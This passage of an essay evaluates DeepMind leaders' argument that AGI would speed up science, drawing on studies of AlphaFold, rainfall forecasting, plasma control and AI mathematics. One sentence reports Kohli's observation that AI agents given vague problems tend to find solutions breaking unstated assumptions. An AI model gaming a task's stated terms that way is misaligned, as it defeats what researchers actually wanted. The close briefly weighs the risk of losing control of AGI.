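Hassabis is more explicit about what AGI would add to scientists' existing tools. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in this interview, from early 2026, he argued that existing models fell short because they lacked true creativity. They could solve hard problems, but he thought coming up with a question worth asking was much harder. As one test, he proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. For the next decade or so, he expected people to supply the hypotheses and to work perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficiently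 with AI. His case for AGI, unlike Kavukcuoglu's, identifies a part of science that better versions of current tools might not reach.

Hassabis wants researchers to address AI's risks with the scientific method, by testing systems rigorously, studying their limits and dangers, and using the results to design safeguards, which they should then monitor. He accepts that building first and asking questions later is sometimes appropriate, but not for something as consequential as AI. Kavukcuoglu's promise of continued human supervision is compatible with Hassabis's approach but much less detailed.

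Both men's arguments fit the mission on Google DeepMind's website, which commits the company to "solving intelligence, to advance science", although the two now divide their time differently. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that he still works very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities have moved away from research on the leading language models.

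## Whether the scientific results support his case

Kavukcuoglu's argument depends on the claims that AI has already sped up science and that a more general system would speed it up further. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, at least for proteins. The second is harder to support, because AlphaFold 2 and the rainfall and plasma systems in his 2021 essay each do only one job.

### AlphaFold's effect on research

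In September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered free access to more than 260 million predicted structures. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) reports that more than three million scientists in 190 countries use it. Google DeepMind (2025) counted more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The second figure apparently includes indirect influence. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) estimated it at 218,000 by following chains of citations, so a paper could count without citing AlphaFold itself.

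Heavy use does not show that research got faster. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. Those who built on it submitted experimentally measured structures at a 45–49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2. Patents were also more likely to cite them, though the increase was similar for other recent advances in the field. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". DeepMind supported the work, but the Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

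In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that across the whole field, biologists were solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Both results could be true. Hill and Stein cite other research in which highly productive biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so the adopters might have outperformed their peers without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but matching cannot remove differences that the records miss.

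Experimenters do seem to work differently now. To turn X-ray data into a structure, they often start from a model of a similar protein. When no similar protein has a measured structure, they can start from a prediction instead. By the end of the period Hill and Stein studied, more than half of the new structures in such cases relied on AlphaFold-derived models, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

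Hill and Stein's best evidence of a wider benefit comes from about 570,000 well-documented proteins. AlphaFold's predictions added little for the 8% that already had a measured structure and a great deal for the rest. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins then grew by 15–40% relative to research on the solved ones. Some of this difference may come from researchers switching from solved to unsolved proteins, but it suggests that the lack of a structure had been holding researchers back.

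Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early-stage drug research, which they measured using published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies often keep such tests private. They also think it is too early to expect new drugs on the market, or even in clinical trials.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led experimenters to study unfamiliar proteins. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, the rate of new experimental structures rose by 41%, but the growth came from proteins whose structures were already in the public archive. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and new kinds of fold became rarer. This worries Mohnen and Gans partly because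 later AI systems will learn from these experiments.

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of experimental work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. Their main estimate assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, so anything else that changed around 2021 could have contributed. But the change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins it predicts confidently, which is hard to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's results. The two teams define novelty differently, which may explain part of the conflict.

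### Prediction without explanation

Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, compares AlphaFold to the work of Johannes Kepler, whose laws predicted the orbits of the planets before Isaac Newton found the principles behind them. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but scientists have not extracted general principles of how proteins fold from it. Rothman, a cell biologist at Yale, writes that many of his colleagues find this "a bit disquieting".

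This is a problem for Kavukcuoglu's claim that AI helps scientists work out the rules behind complicated systems, since protein folding was one of his examples. It matters less for his practical argument. As Rothman points out, X-rays transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics explained them.

### AlphaFold in 2026

DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members left and others moved to Isomorphic Labs or to different projects at Google. The database and prediction server remain available. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising", because DeepMind had set itself a clear problem and largely solved it. Biologists still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules will bind to them.

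Moon's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026) links the closure to Google's focus on Gemini. HWSW's *Leállította a Nobel-díjat nyert AlphaFold-projektet a Google Deepmind* (2026) adds that the company is concentrating on automating science in general. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

DeepMind and others are still working on specialised models. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an open-source atlas made with a tool called ESMFold2 greatly enlarged the set of known proteins. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Google released the AlphaGenome Atlas, which gives predictions for nine billion single-letter changes to DNA, three for each of the about three billion letters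 in the human genome.

### Forecasting rain

*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) describes the rainfall forecasting system from Kavukcuoglu's essay. A neural network takes the four most recent radar maps and generates the next 18, five minutes apart, to make a 90-minute forecast. It also takes random numbers as input, so forecasters can run it repeatedly to get a range of possible outcomes.

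During training, two other networks learn to tell real radar data from generated data. One checks single maps, which discourages blur, and the other checks sequences, which discourages jumpy movement. The generator learns to maximise D + T − λR, where D and T are its scores from these two networks, R measures how far its average forecast is from the rain that fell, and λ is a weight, set to 20. Without the R term, the forecasts looked realistic but put the rain in the wrong places.

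The team trained the system on British radar data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. Fifty-six Met Office meteorologists each ranked forecasts for 20 episodes of medium or heavy rain. The forecasts came from DeepMind's system, another neural network and PySTEPS, a widely used program that moves the existing rain along with the estimated wind. The meteorologists could see what had happened but not which method had produced each forecast. They ranked DeepMind's system first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases.

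The blind ranking is good evidence, because the judges were the people who would use such forecasts. But they were judging past weather and had no warnings to issue. Those who preferred another method said DeepMind's system let heavy rain fade too much by 90 minutes and had trouble with isolated showers. Kavukcuoglu's statement that it can "accurately predict heavy rainfall in the next 90 minutes" is therefore too strong. Ravuri and colleagues write that predicting heavy rain at the longer end of that range remains difficult for every method.

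Later systems added more knowledge of the weather. *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (2023) combines a generative network with physical principles of how rain moves. A January 2026 review, *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, credits this approach with reducing unnatural motion in the forecasts. It also describes MetNet-3, which learns from weather station data. Progress in this field since 2021 has come at least partly from making the models more specialised.

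### Controlling a plasma

The fusion experiment used TCV, a ring-shaped research reactor, or tokamak, in Lausanne. Engineers usually design several controllers for its magnetic coils and have to redo much of the work for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network that sets the voltages of all 19 control coils.

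The network learned in a simulator. For each experiment, the researchers wrote a reward that rose as the plasma came closer to the desired position, current and shape. A large network, the critic, learned to estimate future rewards, and a smaller one, the actor, used those estimates to learn which voltages to choose. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. Only the actor ran on the reactor, where it computed a new set of voltages 10,000 times a second and had 50 microseconds for each.

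A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network, which needed no further training on the real machine. In a basic test, the plasma's outline was typically within 0.75 cm of the target, in a vessel about 51 cm wide. The network also produced:

- elongated plasmas, which hold heat better but are harder to keep stable;
- a shape proposed for ITER, the international fusion experiment;
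- a "negative triangularity" plasma, whose cross-section resembles a reversed letter D;
- a "snowflake", which spreads escaping particles over more of the wall;
- two separate droplets of plasma, held in the vessel together for 200 milliseconds.

Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have produced the droplets too, with much more design work. The main gain was that physicists could try a new shape by changing the reward and retraining. The method was general, but each experiment still needed its own trained network. The experiments covered only magnetic control, so they did not test Kavukcuoglu's idea that fusion as a whole needs a general algorithm.

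DeepMind released the code for TORAX, a plasma simulator, in May 2024, according to an update to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). In his 2026 essay, Kohli still uses the Lausanne work as his example of AI in fusion and ranks plasma control among the toughest challenges in science.

### The objection from specialised models

Specialised systems like AlphaFold 2 are evidence that AI is valuable in science, but a laboratory could build a hundred more of them without building AGI. Kavukcuoglu's conclusion holds only if generality adds something that a collection of specialised models could not provide.

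DeepMind also chose its problems carefully. Kohli described four conditions in an interview with Lubroth (2026), in *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*. Scientists in the field must agree that a solution would be transformative, that it will come eventually, and that it is more than five to ten years away. DeepMind must believe it can succeed in a half or a third of the time they expect. Kohli's unit has taken on about two problems a year for eight or nine years, perhaps 16 to 18 in all, but he does not say how many attempts failed.

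The problems DeepMind expects to solve quickly probably suit AI unusually well. Protein folding met Hassabis's criteria for a problem ready for AI, such as plentiful data and a clear objective. Whole cells suit AI much less well. They can behave differently from one sample to another, and Kohli told Lubroth that the existing data are too noisy and too scarce. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do for most of biology, let alone for sciences that lack an agreed measure of progress.

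Kohli expects other fields to catch up as researchers collect data and build ways to measure progress. That may happen, but they would have to do much of the same kind of work that biologists had already done for proteins before DeepMind arrived.

The selection effect is still compatible with Kavukcuoglu's case. If specialised models work best on well-defined problems with plenty of data, then a system that could define problems and decide which data to collect would be more useful on other problems. His three examples don't show whether such a system would succeed.

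### What general-purpose models have done

Specialised and general work overlap more than the objection implies. The rainfall and plasma systems borrowed methods from image generation and robotics, and Kohli gives an example of ideas moving from a specialised system to a general one. AlphaProof, which was built for mathematics, combines a language model with the trial-and-error learning that DeepMind had used for chess and Go. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Gemini that incorporated some findings from AlphaProof solved five.

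Newer systems use general-purpose models to do research directly. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose computer programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the better ones. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. Kohli reports that it matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. AlphaEvolve has also made Google's computing infrastructure more efficient. The same design can therefore work on very different problems, but only if people can write a program that scores the answers.

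AI co-scientist, which Google built on Gemini 2.0 and launched in 2025, can work on less clearly defined questions. Scientists give it a goal, and a group of AI agents uses the published literature to propose hypotheses and experiments. Kohli reports promising laboratory tests of its ideas on drug repurposing, treatment targets and antimicrobial resistance. Lubroth mentions that in 48 hours it arrived at a mechanism of gene transfer in bacteria that a laboratory had spent more than ten years working out and had not yet published. The comparison overstates the system's speed advantage, because the laboratory presumably also had to find the question and test the answer.

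The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that Lean can check. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any fast method to do it. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

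In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its general-purpose model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that some do not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, had appeared in November.

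Kohli wrote in his 2026 essay that AI had not yet solved any of the grand challenges in mathematics, but that it was only a matter of time. The proofs support his prediction, and they make it hard to argue that only specialised models can produce important science. They do not show how well the same models would do in a laboratory. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a biologist has to run an experiment to test a new hypothesis.

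### What faster answers leave undone

DeepMind has a laboratory for testing its biological predictions and is building an automated one for materials. DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable, but Kohli notes that researchers must still make the promising ones and test their properties.

The slow steps in a project limit how much it gains from speeding up the others. If AI eliminated a share s of the time a project takes, the project would finish 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so eliminating 80% of the time would make it five times as fast. In drug development, clinical trials would still take time, because doctors have to follow patients long enough to learn whether a treatment is safe and works. An AGI might design better trials or choose better drugs to test, but it could not make a disease run its course faster.

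Choosing the question may become another bottleneck. Kohli writes that scientists who use AI agents must specify problems precisely, or the agents tend to find solutions that break unstated assumptions. He expects people to keep defining the problems for the foreseeable future. An AGI might be able to define them too, which would be an advantage over today's tools, but no result so far demonstrates this.

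In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using them as benchmarks. Their complaint resembles Rothman's about AlphaFold, though mathematicians can at least study the argument in a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction, and other mathematicians may learn a good deal from it.

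Predictions can be useful without a new theory of what they predict, as flood warnings are, and Kavukcuoglu's argument is mostly about practical benefits of that kind. But for someone who wants to know why proteins fold as they do, getting correct predictions faster is only a start.

### Benefits and risks

Even if AGI would greatly speed up science, that alone would not show that anyone should build it. The relevant benefit is what AGI would add to specialised models and existing general-purpose models, which may shrink as those models improve. That benefit has to be weighed against the probability and severity of the harms, including the loss of control that Kavukcuoglu himself now mentions.

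If AGI is delayed, people will die of diseases that an earlier AGI might have helped to cure. But a society that waits can still build AGI later, whereas it may be unable to recover from losing control of one. Weighing these harms requires estimates of the danger, which can't be derived from AlphaFold's record or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
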